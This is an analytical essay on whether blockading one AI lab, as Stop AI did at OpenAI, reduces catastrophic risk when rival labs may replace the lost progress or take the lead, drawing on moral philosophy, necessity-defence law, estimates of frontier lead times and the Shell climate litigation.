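# Does obstructing one AI lab reduce risk if its rivals carry on? Replaceability and race dynamics as objections to disruptive protest

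## The protests and the two objections to them

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small activist group from the San Francisco Bay Area, chained shut the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The group believes that the systems OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hopes to build next could cause human extinction. Activists have blocked or occupied the premises of AI companies several times since 2024. One objection to these protests is that rival companies will make the same progress anyway. Another is that the lead will pass to less careful developers.

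### The blockade and the trial

According to the San Francisco District Attorney's press release on the later trial, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, OpenAI called 911, and officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue a few feet away on the public sidewalk. The protesters refused to move, the police cited them, and the chain came off the door.

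KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Sam Kirchner, one of the group's two founders, had announced through a bullhorn that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". KQED also reported that the offices were closed that Saturday. The three people charged readily admitted that they had prevented business operations, but blocking a door at an empty building can hardly have delayed OpenAI's research much.

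Stop AI planned to do more than slow OpenAI. It had been blocking the company's doors since the previous October, when *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, by one of the group's organisers, gave the reasons. The organiser predicted that the blockades would be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, and that many other communities would then have to help restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies use. The organiser also expected arrests and a trial. If the defendants won, the group might be free to block entrances indefinitely.

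The defendant at trial was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) explained that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses illegal conduct if the defendant acted to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave expert testimony for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

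The Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and a supporter of the defendant, as saying that the jury had rejected the necessity defence. A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, so the jurors may have doubted the danger, or they may have accepted it but doubted that chaining a door could reduce it. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the objections to obstruction, which concern only whether chaining the door could help.

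Judge Michael Begert dismissed one of the four counts, interfering with a business, "because of first amendment issues" (the First Amendment protects speech and assembly), Kaufmyn's lawyer said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Some later news reports still list that count. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer calculated that she would serve seven days, starting on 14 August, because each day in jail earned two days of credit. She was still in jail on 19 August, when she spoke by telephone for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

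Her case has not deterred others. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington for two hours, four days before her jail term began.

### What Stop AI wants, and how PauseAI differs

Stop AI proposes that governments permanently ban AGI. Governments would force companies to end all work on general-purpose models, which the group defines as any model at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They would also destroy existing models, disband the companies or divisions that make them, and track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. As a first step, they would outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, about the amount used to train GPT-4.

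These demands would apply to every company. If governments met them, no rival could carry on, at least in the countries that took part. The difficulty is that a blockade stops work at only one company, for a few hours, while the others continue.

The proposal describes two ways civil disobedience could achieve the group's demand. The main one is to spread the word until 3.5% of the population has joined in peaceful protest, a threshold the group takes from research on campaigns against governments. The second is more direct. According to the proposal, a few protesters could "very easily stop the development" of AGI by repeatedly barricading the offices and data centres of AI companies. Both objections apply most strongly to this second claim. To stop development this way, protesters would have to block every leading company at once and keep doing so, and they have not come close to that so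 far.

PauseAI, the other well-known protest group, uses only legal means and has a milder demand, a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems" (Transformer, *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*). Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. Kirchner and his co-founder Guido Reichstadter started out in PauseAI, but its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

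The two objections apply to obstruction, meaning non-violent action that physically hinders a company's work. They don't apply to a typical PauseAI event, such as the march that PauseAI UK helped to organise in February 2026, when around 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, because a march like this doesn't slow any company's progress. Obstruction also excludes violence and threats, such as the attempted firebombing in April 2026 of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which both groups condemned.

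### What a blocked door can change

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training starts with pre-training, a long phase in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. Later phases shape how the model behaves and teach it particular skills. Training takes place in data centres, often far from the company's offices, so blocking an office entrance doesn't interrupt a training run in progress. However, the company can lose staff time, and with it some of the preparation for the next run.

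Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or adapt these open-weight models. This matters for both objections because a published model gives every rival a starting point, and a later blockade cannot undo the release.

Judging what an action achieved requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. The comparison has to cover every lab in the field, not just the one that was blockaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blockade delays the leading lab by ten days and that the next lab was three days behind. The leader would have reached some new capability on 1 June. Instead, the second lab gets there first, on 4 June, and the former leader follows on 11 June.

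The obstructed lab has lost ten days, but the most advanced capability in the world arrives only three days later than it would have without the action. Those three days are the frontier delay. Rivals have made up the other seven days, which gives a replacement rate of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. No rival had to work faster, because one of them was already close behind the leader. If the protesters had blocked the second lab instead, there would have been no frontier delay.

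### The two objections, premise by premise

Both objections concern the direct effect of obstruction, the change in risk that comes from slowing the obstructed lab itself. The replaceability objection holds that this effect is close to nothing:

1. Slowing a lab lowers the risk of catastrophe only if dangerous capabilities arrive later in the world as a whole.
2. When one lab loses progress, its rivals make up nearly all of it, so that the frontier delay is close to zero.
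3. It makes little difference to the risk which of these developers gets there first.
4. Therefore obstructing one lab changes the risk very little.

People who make this objection usually state the second premise but not the third, which the argument also needs. If it mattered a great deal which lab came first, obstructing one could change the risk considerably, for better or worse, even if it delayed nothing.

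Stop AI's proposal addresses the international version of the objection, which concerns China and Russia. The group answers that the leading companies are all in the United States, so it must stop them there first and can then support peaceful resistance abroad. This sets the order of work but does not rebut the second premise, and the group itself accepts that AGI built in China would be just as deadly.

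The displacement objection reaches a worse conclusion, that obstruction raises the risk:

1. The obstructed lab takes more care than the developers close behind it. It might test its models longer before release, for example, or hold back a model that it considers unsafe.
2. When it loses progress, one of those developers makes up enough of the loss to move ahead.
3. That developer does not make up the lost care as well.
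4. The harm from having a less careful developer in front outweighs the benefit of any delay.
5. Therefore obstructing the lab raises the risk.

The replaceability objection holds if rivals make up the progress that the obstructed lab loses. The displacement objection holds only if those rivals are also less careful than that lab, though it can hold at a lower replacement rate. In the invented example, the blockade gives the world three more days and puts a new lab in the lead. Whether that is a good exchange depends entirely on how the two labs compare. If the new leader is more careful, both the delay and the change of leader lower the risk.

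A critic therefore cannot press both objections at full strength against the same blockade, because the replaceability objection assumes that it hardly matters which lab leads, while the race objection assumes that it matters a lot. A critic who is unsure how the labs compare can still coherently argue that a blockade is useless at best and harmful at worst, but must then explain why it could not also help, since the lab behind might just as easily turn out to be the more careful one. Both objections also depend on rivals being close enough to take over. If the leader is a year ahead, a ten-day setback delays the frontier by the full ten days and leaves the same company in front, so both objections fail.

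Defenders of obstruction can accept all of this and reply that a blockade is meant to reduce risk indirectly, by leading to new norms, laws or agreements that cover many labs. If a rule binds every lab, no rival is free to pick up the lost work, so on this view the replacement rate at one company does not matter.

### The questions to answer

Anyone who wants to judge an act of obstruction therefore has several things to find out, most of them factual:

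1. Is "someone else will do it" a good objection in the first place, and what does the person who raises it have to show? Courts meet the same problem when they decide what counts as a cause.
2. How much of the lost progress do rivals make up, and how long is the frontier delay that remains?
3. Who moves ahead when one lab falls back, and does that developer take less care?
4. Do the labs become less cautious when the lead narrows, even if nobody overtakes? This is the matter of race dynamics, the way in which competition to be first changes how much risk each developer accepts. The prize may be large: Russell, testifying in a different case, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, said that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", as ABC News reported.
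5. Would developers abroad fill the gap if those at home slowed down?
6. Does pressure on one company lead to rules for all of them? Kaufmyn and her co-organisers have begun to take their protests to San Francisco's City Hall, on the ground that legislators are the ones who have to stop the companies.
7. What are the protesters asking the company to do? A demand that one lab stop whatever the others do is open to both objections in a way that a demand on all labs together may not be, and the "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March 2026 is a case to test this on.

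## Whether "someone else will do it" is a good objection

Philosophers have mostly discussed "someone else will do it" as an excuse for taking part in something harmful. Critics of a blockade use the same premise to argue that the blockade prevents nothing. The premise can be a weak excuse for doing harmful work and still count strongly against a blockade, because stopping others from doing such work needs more justification than refusing to do it oneself.

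### The argument as an excuse

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. If this excuses him, it excuses nearly anyone, even a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to do that job. Most people would reject the excuse from a hired killer, but anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

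Glover does judge acts that way, so he responds by counting more of the consequences. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. Refusing on principle may slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and deliberately work slowly, but he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover concedes that if the scientist is unknown and poor and has a large family to feed, the side effects may favour taking the job, and Glover thinks we should then accept the argument.

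The philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of this approach, described a similar case in 1973. According to the University of Notre Dame's course page *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, and says that the job will not go away if George refuses it. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) reports that the person who would take it instead is far more zealous about the work. George's refusal would therefore speed up the research, and the displacement objection predicts a similar result when a blockade holds back a careful lab.

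Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would have to tell George to accept the job. He argued that George nevertheless has a strong reason to refuse, because the work goes against his deepest commitments. Glover calls a related idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer for the sake of one person's clean hands.

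### Why it works better as an objection

An employee who leaves a frontier lab because he thinks its work is dangerous does not have to show that leaving will delay anything, because he breaks no law and imposes little on anyone else. A protester who chains the lab's door shut imposes more on others, and she usually justifies this by saying it makes a catastrophe less likely. If rivals make up all the lost progress and nothing else changes, she has imposed on those people without reducing the risk.

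Williams's argument cannot justify her protest, because she was not building the system. George's commitments give him a reason to turn the job down, but they do not entitle him to lock the laboratory so that nobody else can do the work. Some protesters, unlike Stop AI, may block a door only to register dissent. The replaceability objection does not apply to them, because they don't claim to delay anything.

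The excuse and the objection also need different evidence. If an engineer turns down a job at OpenAI, another applicant takes it, and OpenAI still has its money, hardware and other staff. If protesters shut OpenAI, rivals need their own researchers and hardware to make up the work. A lab can therefore be hard to replace even if its individual engineers are not. To show that a blockade is useless, a critic has to compare the whole field with and without the blockade. A long queue of applicants at one company is poor evidence that the blockade would make no difference.

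MacAskill gives the simplest version of this calculation. Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. Such jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, someone nearly as good would take it and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves only one additional life a week. For a lab, this would correspond to a replacement rate of 0.9. MacAskill adds in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated in practice.

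One complication is what Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the iteration effect: whoever fills a job leaves a gap elsewhere, which someone else fills, and so on. A rival lab that hires researchers to exploit a competitor's setback also takes them from other work. If that work was also AI research, part of the apparent replacement is only research effort moved from one place to another.

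The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the replaceability argument, but played it down in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). The article advised readers to ask anyone who claims low impact on these grounds to elaborate, because confidence in such a claim takes much more detailed analysis. Critics of a blockade should meet the same standard. They may be right that rivals would make up the lost work, but they can't infer how much or how soon just from the fact that rivals exist.

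### Small differences and no difference

Critics often switch between saying that a blockade makes no difference and saying that it makes very little. Glover treats these as separate arguments, and he thinks the second often fails. One mistake is to measure an act against the size of the problem. A donation that saves one person from famine leaves the famine almost as large as before, but it matters as much to that person as it would if nobody else were starving. A three-day delay may likewise be tiny compared with the whole danger from AI and still be worth having, if people can do something useful with it.

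His other point concerns harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although all the lunches are gone. Glover infers that when harm is a matter of degree and a hundred similar acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm and not as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

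Voting is different because a single vote either decides who wins or doesn't affect the result. A voter who is certain that her vote won't be decisive can't expect to change the result, but the case for voting gets stronger as the result becomes less certain. It isn't obvious which of these patterns the risk from AI follows. If the danger falls a little with every extra day of preparation, a short frontier delay has a small but real value. If the danger depends on whether some safeguard is ready before a dangerous system arrives, most short delays will make no difference, but a few will allow the safeguard to be ready in time.

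But nobody knows the dates in advance. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to be ready on any day in a thousand-day period, and the dangerous system would arrive somewhere in the middle. A three-day delay then has a three-in-a-thousand chance of letting the safeguard come first. That chance is small, but it would matter a good deal if the harm were human extinction. The critic can fairly reply that the blockade may also have harmful side effects of a similar size. If the blockade doesn't delay the frontier at all, it has no such direct benefit to weigh against them.

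### Acts that many people do together

The best reply to the objection is to judge a blockade as part of what many people do together. In the best-known version of this idea, Derek Parfit argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even when the harm would have happened without it. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. If five labs are each about to build the same catastrophic system, the catastrophe would happen even if any one of them stopped. On Parfit's view, this does not excuse any of them, because together they cause it.

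This weakens the excuse. To defend a blockade, one has to reverse the principle and say that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together prevent harm. This defence requires such a set to exist. In the earlier example, one lab would reach a new capability on 1 June and a second on 4 June. Suppose that a third would reach it on 6 June and that each blockade delays a lab by ten days.

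| Labs blockaded | The capability first arrives | Frontier delay |
|---|---|---|
| Third lab only | 1 June | none |
| Leader only | 4 June | 3 days |
| Leader and second lab | 6 June | 5 days |
| All three | 11 June | 10 days |

What a blockade contributes depends on which other blockades take place. Blockading the third lab achieves nothing by itself, but it adds five days if others are already holding up the first two. Crediting each of the three blockades with a third of the ten days, whatever the others do, ignores this. Parfit himself rejected that kind of accounting, which he called the share-of-the-total view. The reply from collective action therefore succeeds only if protesters affect enough labs. If a fourth lab were due on 7 June and the protesters couldn't reach it, blockading the other three would delay the frontier by six days, however long the blockades lasted.

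Parfit later changed his mind about the principle. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote of his earlier claim that "the mistake was mine", and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The table suggests why a consequentialist might manage without them. We already get the five days by asking what this blockade adds, given what the other protesters are doing.

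Another way to make the collective reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this too. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a proper description of an act must include what other people are doing, and that asking what would happen if everyone did it then gives the same answer as asking about the single act. If the description leaves other people out, following the answer can lead to disaster. Glover's example is a country in a nuclear standoff that disarms because the world would be safer if every country did. If no others do, an enemy may destroy it. Similarly, the world would be safer if protesters stopped every lab, but that doesn't show that stopping one makes it safer.

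Fairness may give people a reason to join a campaign that is already working, so that others don't have to do all the work. Glover accepts this only where staying out makes the work harder for the rest, as when one person stops helping to push a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, replies that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. Either way, fairness does not make an ineffective campaign effective. A blockade might draw in more people and so help create the wider campaign it needs. Glover would call this a spiral, but it is an indirect effect and needs separate evidence.

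### Can a lab's progress be replaceable and its caution irreplaceable?

Suppose a lab says that others would build the same systems if it stopped, and also that the world is safer with a careful company like itself in the lead. A protester may object that the lab is being inconsistent, since it calls itself replaceable when asked to stop but special when explaining why it should continue.

The two claims can be consistent, as MacAskill's discussion of controversial careers shows. He imagines Sophie taking a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away her salary. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and produce as much carbon dioxide or more, because a typical engineer doesn't share her concern about emissions. MacAskill thinks the same can hold for a financial trader who avoids the most damaging trades. He also gives the real example of Oskar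 Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

A lab can use this defence only if it takes the place of a worse one. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If a careful lab with a 2% chance replaces one of the five, the total falls to about 36%. But if only four labs would have existed without the careful one, the total would have been about 34%, so its joining raises the risk slightly. These figures leave out any good influence the careful lab has on the others.

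The lab must also not speed up the field. Sophie's defence depends on her producing no more carbon dioxide than her replacement would, and Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A lab that works as fast as it can to stay in front is in a different position. If its discoveries help rivals, some of the field's progress would not have happened without it, so its own progress was not fully replaceable.

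The hardest condition to meet is that the lab's care must still protect people when careless rivals are close behind. Sophie's lower emissions help whatever her colleagues do, because emissions add up. But if one careless lab can cause a catastrophe, a careful lab with a three-day lead provides only three days of safety, unless it can use its position to change how the others behave. The closer its rivals are, the more believable it is that they would do the same work without it, but the less its own caution protects people.

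MacAskill also warns that people who enter a lucrative profession for altruistic reasons may come to share their colleagues' values. A lab that joins a competition to make it safer runs a similar risk, so its early caution is not enough evidence that it will stay cautious.

A lab that can meet these conditions has a coherent defence, and accusing the lab of hypocrisy doesn't refute that defence. But the lab can no longer use the replaceability objection against protesters, and it must show that it is more careful than the developers that would overtake it.

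### The causal link in the necessity defence

Courts face a similar problem when protesters plead necessity. The leading federal ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991), from the appeals court that covers California and other western states. In December 1989, thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed simulated blood on its counters and walls, and obstructed its work in protest at American involvement in El Salvador. Three of them appealed against their convictions because the trial judge had not let them argue necessity. The court said that such defendants must at least plausibly show four things:

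1. They faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser.
2. The harm they were trying to prevent was imminent.
3. They had good reason to expect a direct causal link between what they did and the prevention of that harm.
4. They had no legal alternative.

In the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Schwartz calls this definition typical of federal law. Another federal appeals court had already required a direct causal relationship in a nuclear weapons protest case, *United States v. Esther Cassidy, John Schuchardt* (1979).

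The Ninth Circuit described necessity as an essentially utilitarian defence, which excuses a crime because it does more good than harm. A crime that cannot reduce the harm is therefore not excused. Replaceability is a serious objection to a blockade for the same reason. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but doubted that the defence should rest on utilitarian theory alone.

The court also distinguished direct from indirect civil disobedience. In direct civil disobedience, people break the law they are protesting against, as civil rights protesters did by sitting at segregated lunch counters, or they stop officials from carrying it out in a specific case where it would cause a particular harm. The judges gave the hypothetical example of protesters physically blocking the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city had ordered added to its drinking water. In indirect civil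 disobedience, people break some other law to change a policy. The tax office protest was indirect, and the court thought it unlikely to reduce the killing in El Salvador because Congress, "another volitional actor not controlled by the protestor", would first have to change its mind.

A blockade of an AI company doesn't fit either category neatly. The protesters don't object to the law of trespass, but they claim to obstruct the dangerous work itself, so they look more like the people blocking the delivery. The replaceability objection is then that a second lorry is on another road, and the poison will reach the water even if the blockade stops the first. If the protesters answer that their real aim is new laws, they face the difficulty in *Schoon*, because legislators have to act before anyone is safer. That is a serious problem in court, where defendants must reasonably anticipate the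 result, but it is less serious in ethics, where a modest chance of a very large benefit can count for a lot.

*Schoon* does not settle the legal question for AI protesters. The court ruled out the defence only for indirect protests against congressional policies, and a private company's research is not a congressional policy. The ruling also concerns federal law, but Kaufmyn was tried in a California state court.

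The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), requires the defendant to prove that six things are more likely true than not: she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, she had no adequate legal alternative, she did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, she actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm, a reasonable person would have believed it too, and she did not substantially contribute to the emergency. The instruction has no separate causal element.

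The Ninth Circuit's federal model instruction, *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, requires the defendant to have reasonably anticipated that her conduct "would prevent such harm". California's wording may leave slightly more room for someone who saw her blockade as one necessary part of a larger effort. But it is still hard to call an act necessary to prevent a harm if a reasonable person would expect the harm to happen anyway. Protesters who fear a future AI system must also show an emergency. In *People v. Weber* (1984), a California court required an "immediate, imminent fear" and held that a cause or a potential danger was not enough.

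The displacement objection can also be raised under the California instruction, which requires that the defendant's acts create no greater danger than the one avoided. A jury could accept that AI threatens human life and still reject the defence because it thought the blockade would put a more reckless company in the lead.

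## Estimating how much of the lost progress rivals make up

The claim that rivals will make up the lost work is a claim about the replacement rate. If a lab loses d months of progress and the frontier is delayed by D months, the rate is 1 − D/d. No experiment can measure this rate directly, because nobody can observe the same months both with and without the interruption, but simple arithmetic rules out some values.

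### The smaller of two numbers

In the earlier example, the leader lost ten days, but the frontier slipped by only three because the next lab was three days behind. More generally, if something stops the leader for d months and the nearest unaffected rival is g months behind, the frontier slips by at most the smaller of d and g. The delay is shorter still if the halted lab later catches up on some of the work.

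Rivals therefore make up at least 1 − g/d of the loss if the halt is longer than the lead, but they may make up none of it if the halt is shorter.

Outsiders cannot observe g, but they can estimate it roughly. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model stayed first for about seven weeks. If we use seven weeks as an estimate of g, we get the following limits.

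| Progress the leader loses | Frontier delay, at most | Replacement rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0 |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 0 |
| 6 months | 7 weeks | 0.73 |
| 12 months | 7 weeks | 0.87 |

Critics usually raise the replaceability objection against blockades, but it is much stronger against long halts. If a blockade delays the leading lab by a day, a rival seven weeks behind cannot make up that day. If protesters closed the leading lab for a year, however, they would gain at most seven weeks of delay, and closing it for a second year would add nothing.

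The one-day figure is generous to the protesters, because d measures lost progress rather than how long a door stays shut, and staff can work from home or catch up later in the week. For Stop AI's blockade of a closed office in February 2025, d was probably close to zero. A critic can fairly say that such a blockade delays nothing, but that is mainly because the lab loses almost no progress, rather than because rivals make up for it.

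### What the seven weeks leave out

Leads vary widely around the median. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A twelve-month halt at OpenAI starting the day GPT-4 came out could have delayed the frontier by most of a year.

A model's time at the top can also understate or overstate its developer's lead over rivals. That time ends when any model scores higher, including one from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows OpenAI's o1-mini, so o1-mini's time at the top understates OpenAI's lead over the next company. When a rival takes first place, the old leader's time at the top can overstate its lead, because the rival has usually beaten the old leader's score and so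 must have matched it somewhat earlier.

Another way to estimate g is to convert a gap in points into time. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 when it took first place in June 2026, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that one-point gap equals 26 days of progress. But the 90% confidence interval for o1, for example, is nearly three points wide, or about ten weeks of progress. With errors of that size, the index often can't show which company is ahead, let alone by how many days.

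The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. By 7 August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical capabilities in cyberattack, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September. An August estimate of OpenAI's position based on released models would therefore have been almost four weeks behind, more than half of the seven weeks in question. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the direction of the bias is hard to know.

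Finally, g depends on how many labs stop. Seven weeks is a guess for the case where one leading lab stops and all its rivals keep working. If every company that keeps its weights private stopped at once, the developers of open-weight models would take the lead. Epoch AI found that those models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. If all American labs stopped, Chinese developers would take the lead, and their models have been about seven months behind on average.

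### When rivals speed up or slow down

The limit of seven weeks assumes that the rival carries on exactly as before, which becomes less likely the longer the halt lasts. If the rival works faster by a fraction s for the whole of the halt, it gains s × d months on its old schedule. Once it has overtaken the halted lab, the frontier delay is then g − s × d instead of g. If the rival works more slowly, s is negative and the delay grows. With a seven-week lead and a twelve-month halt, a change of 10% in either direction, a figure chosen only for illustration, would have these effects by the end of the year:

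| Rival's speed during the halt | Frontier delay | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | about 2 weeks | 0.97 |
| Unchanged | 7 weeks | 0.87 |
| 10% slower | about 12 weeks | 0.77 |

If a rival worked between 13% and 14% faster, it would cancel the delay. If it slowed down, the delay would exceed seven weeks, so the simple limit can also be wrong in the protesters' favour. These effects matter little for a one-day blockade, because rivals have no time to react.

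A rival could speed up by taking over some of the halted lab's compute, the processing power used to train and run models, but compute doesn't change hands quickly. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A lab that stops one kind of training for a fortnight keeps its chips and can use them for other work. If it stopped for a year, it might rent them out or cancel its next order, and rivals would probably buy the capacity it gave up. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show whether this would happen.

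Researchers can move to rival labs without bringing any hardware. In 2025, while OpenAI was working normally, Meta hired a number of researchers from it and other companies for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Departures during a halt would therefore not prove that the halt caused them, but a long halt would give people who want to build frontier models a strong reason to leave. Their arrival would raise the replacement rate, though the iteration effect described earlier would offset part of the gain.

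Customers can switch fastest, but a rival needs spare capacity to serve them. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of compute (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that short of compute could serve a halted rival's customers only by diverting compute from other uses. Diverting it from research would slow the company's progress for a time, but over a year or more the new customers' payments would buy more chips. Customers who switch are therefore likely to raise the replacement rate for a long halt, but may lower it for a short one.

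However, rivals also lose something when the leader stops, because they learn from its results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest recent example. OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1, in September 2024, and Google DeepMind took the top score with its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for older kinds of model. If Google learned from o1 that the approach worked, a halt at OpenAI in the summer of 2024 would have held back Google too, and the delay to the frontier could have been longer than OpenAI's lead.

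The dates fit that story but don't prove it, since Google may already have been working on the same idea. Rivals also keep whatever the leader published or revealed before it stopped. They are slowed only once they have used up those results and have to find the next idea themselves. So learning from the leader also matters for a halt of many months, but hardly at all for one of a few days.

If "competition drives progress", as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, then stopping one strong lab also gives its rivals less reason to hurry. But a rival might equally work harder because it sees the halt as a chance to get ahead. Nobody has good evidence on which reaction is more common among AI labs.

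### What happens when an oil company sells less

Economists have a standard way of estimating replacement in the market for fossil fuels. When one producer cuts its supply, the price rises. Other producers respond by producing more, and consumers respond by using less. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price goes up by 1%. The demand elasticity is the corresponding percentage change in consumption, which is negative, so the formula takes its absolute value:

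share replaced = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

Suppose both elasticities are 0.5 and a producer withdraws 1% of the world's oil. The price must rise by about 1% to balance the market. Other producers then supply an extra 0.5% and consumers use 0.5% less, so the other producers replace half of the cut. They would replace all of it only if consumers ignored the price, or if they could expand almost without limit at the same cost.

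Real estimates also tend to fall between no replacement and full replacement. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) considered one in *Milieudefensie v Shell*, a case that the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth brought against the oil company. Two climate researchers, Erickson and Green, cited a study which estimated that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, global consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of lost American production. Producers elsewhere would thus replace 40% to 80% of the lost production.

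In 2021 a lower court ordered Shell to cut its worldwide emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030 (Manifest, *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment*, 2026). The Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024, mainly because climate science provides no agreed percentage for an individual company. It then considered Shell's argument that the order would achieve nothing.

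To decide this, the judges compared what would happen with the order and without it, as one has to do for a blockade. Only about a third of the customer emissions that Shell reported came from oil and gas it produced itself. The rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Shell could therefore obey the order by reselling less, and another trader would supply the same fuel to the same customers. Shell's economic expert pointed to Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy disrupted the oil market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had soon taken over Enron's business.

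Milieudefensie answered that Shell was much harder to replace than Enron, because it also owned tankers, refineries and storage and lent money to smaller producers. The court was not persuaded, reasoning that Shell could sell less fuel and still offer those services to whoever sold the fuel instead. The judges also dismissed as "too speculative" the idea that the order would make other companies more cautious about investing in oil and gas.

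But the Hague Court of Appeal left open the possibility that cutting a single company's output can reduce emissions. It said that other companies can make up for a cut in production less easily than a cut in sales, and found only that Milieudefensie had not shown that a limit on sales would reduce emissions. In a new lawsuit about production, reported in April 2026, Milieudefensie is asking a court to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields. According to Manifest, Shell replied that other producers would develop the same resources.

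The Dutch Supreme Court heard the first case in May 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it will decide, without hearing new evidence, whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and adequately explained their findings of fact. Insurance Journal estimated that the decision would come in early 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) gives the second or third quarter of 2027.

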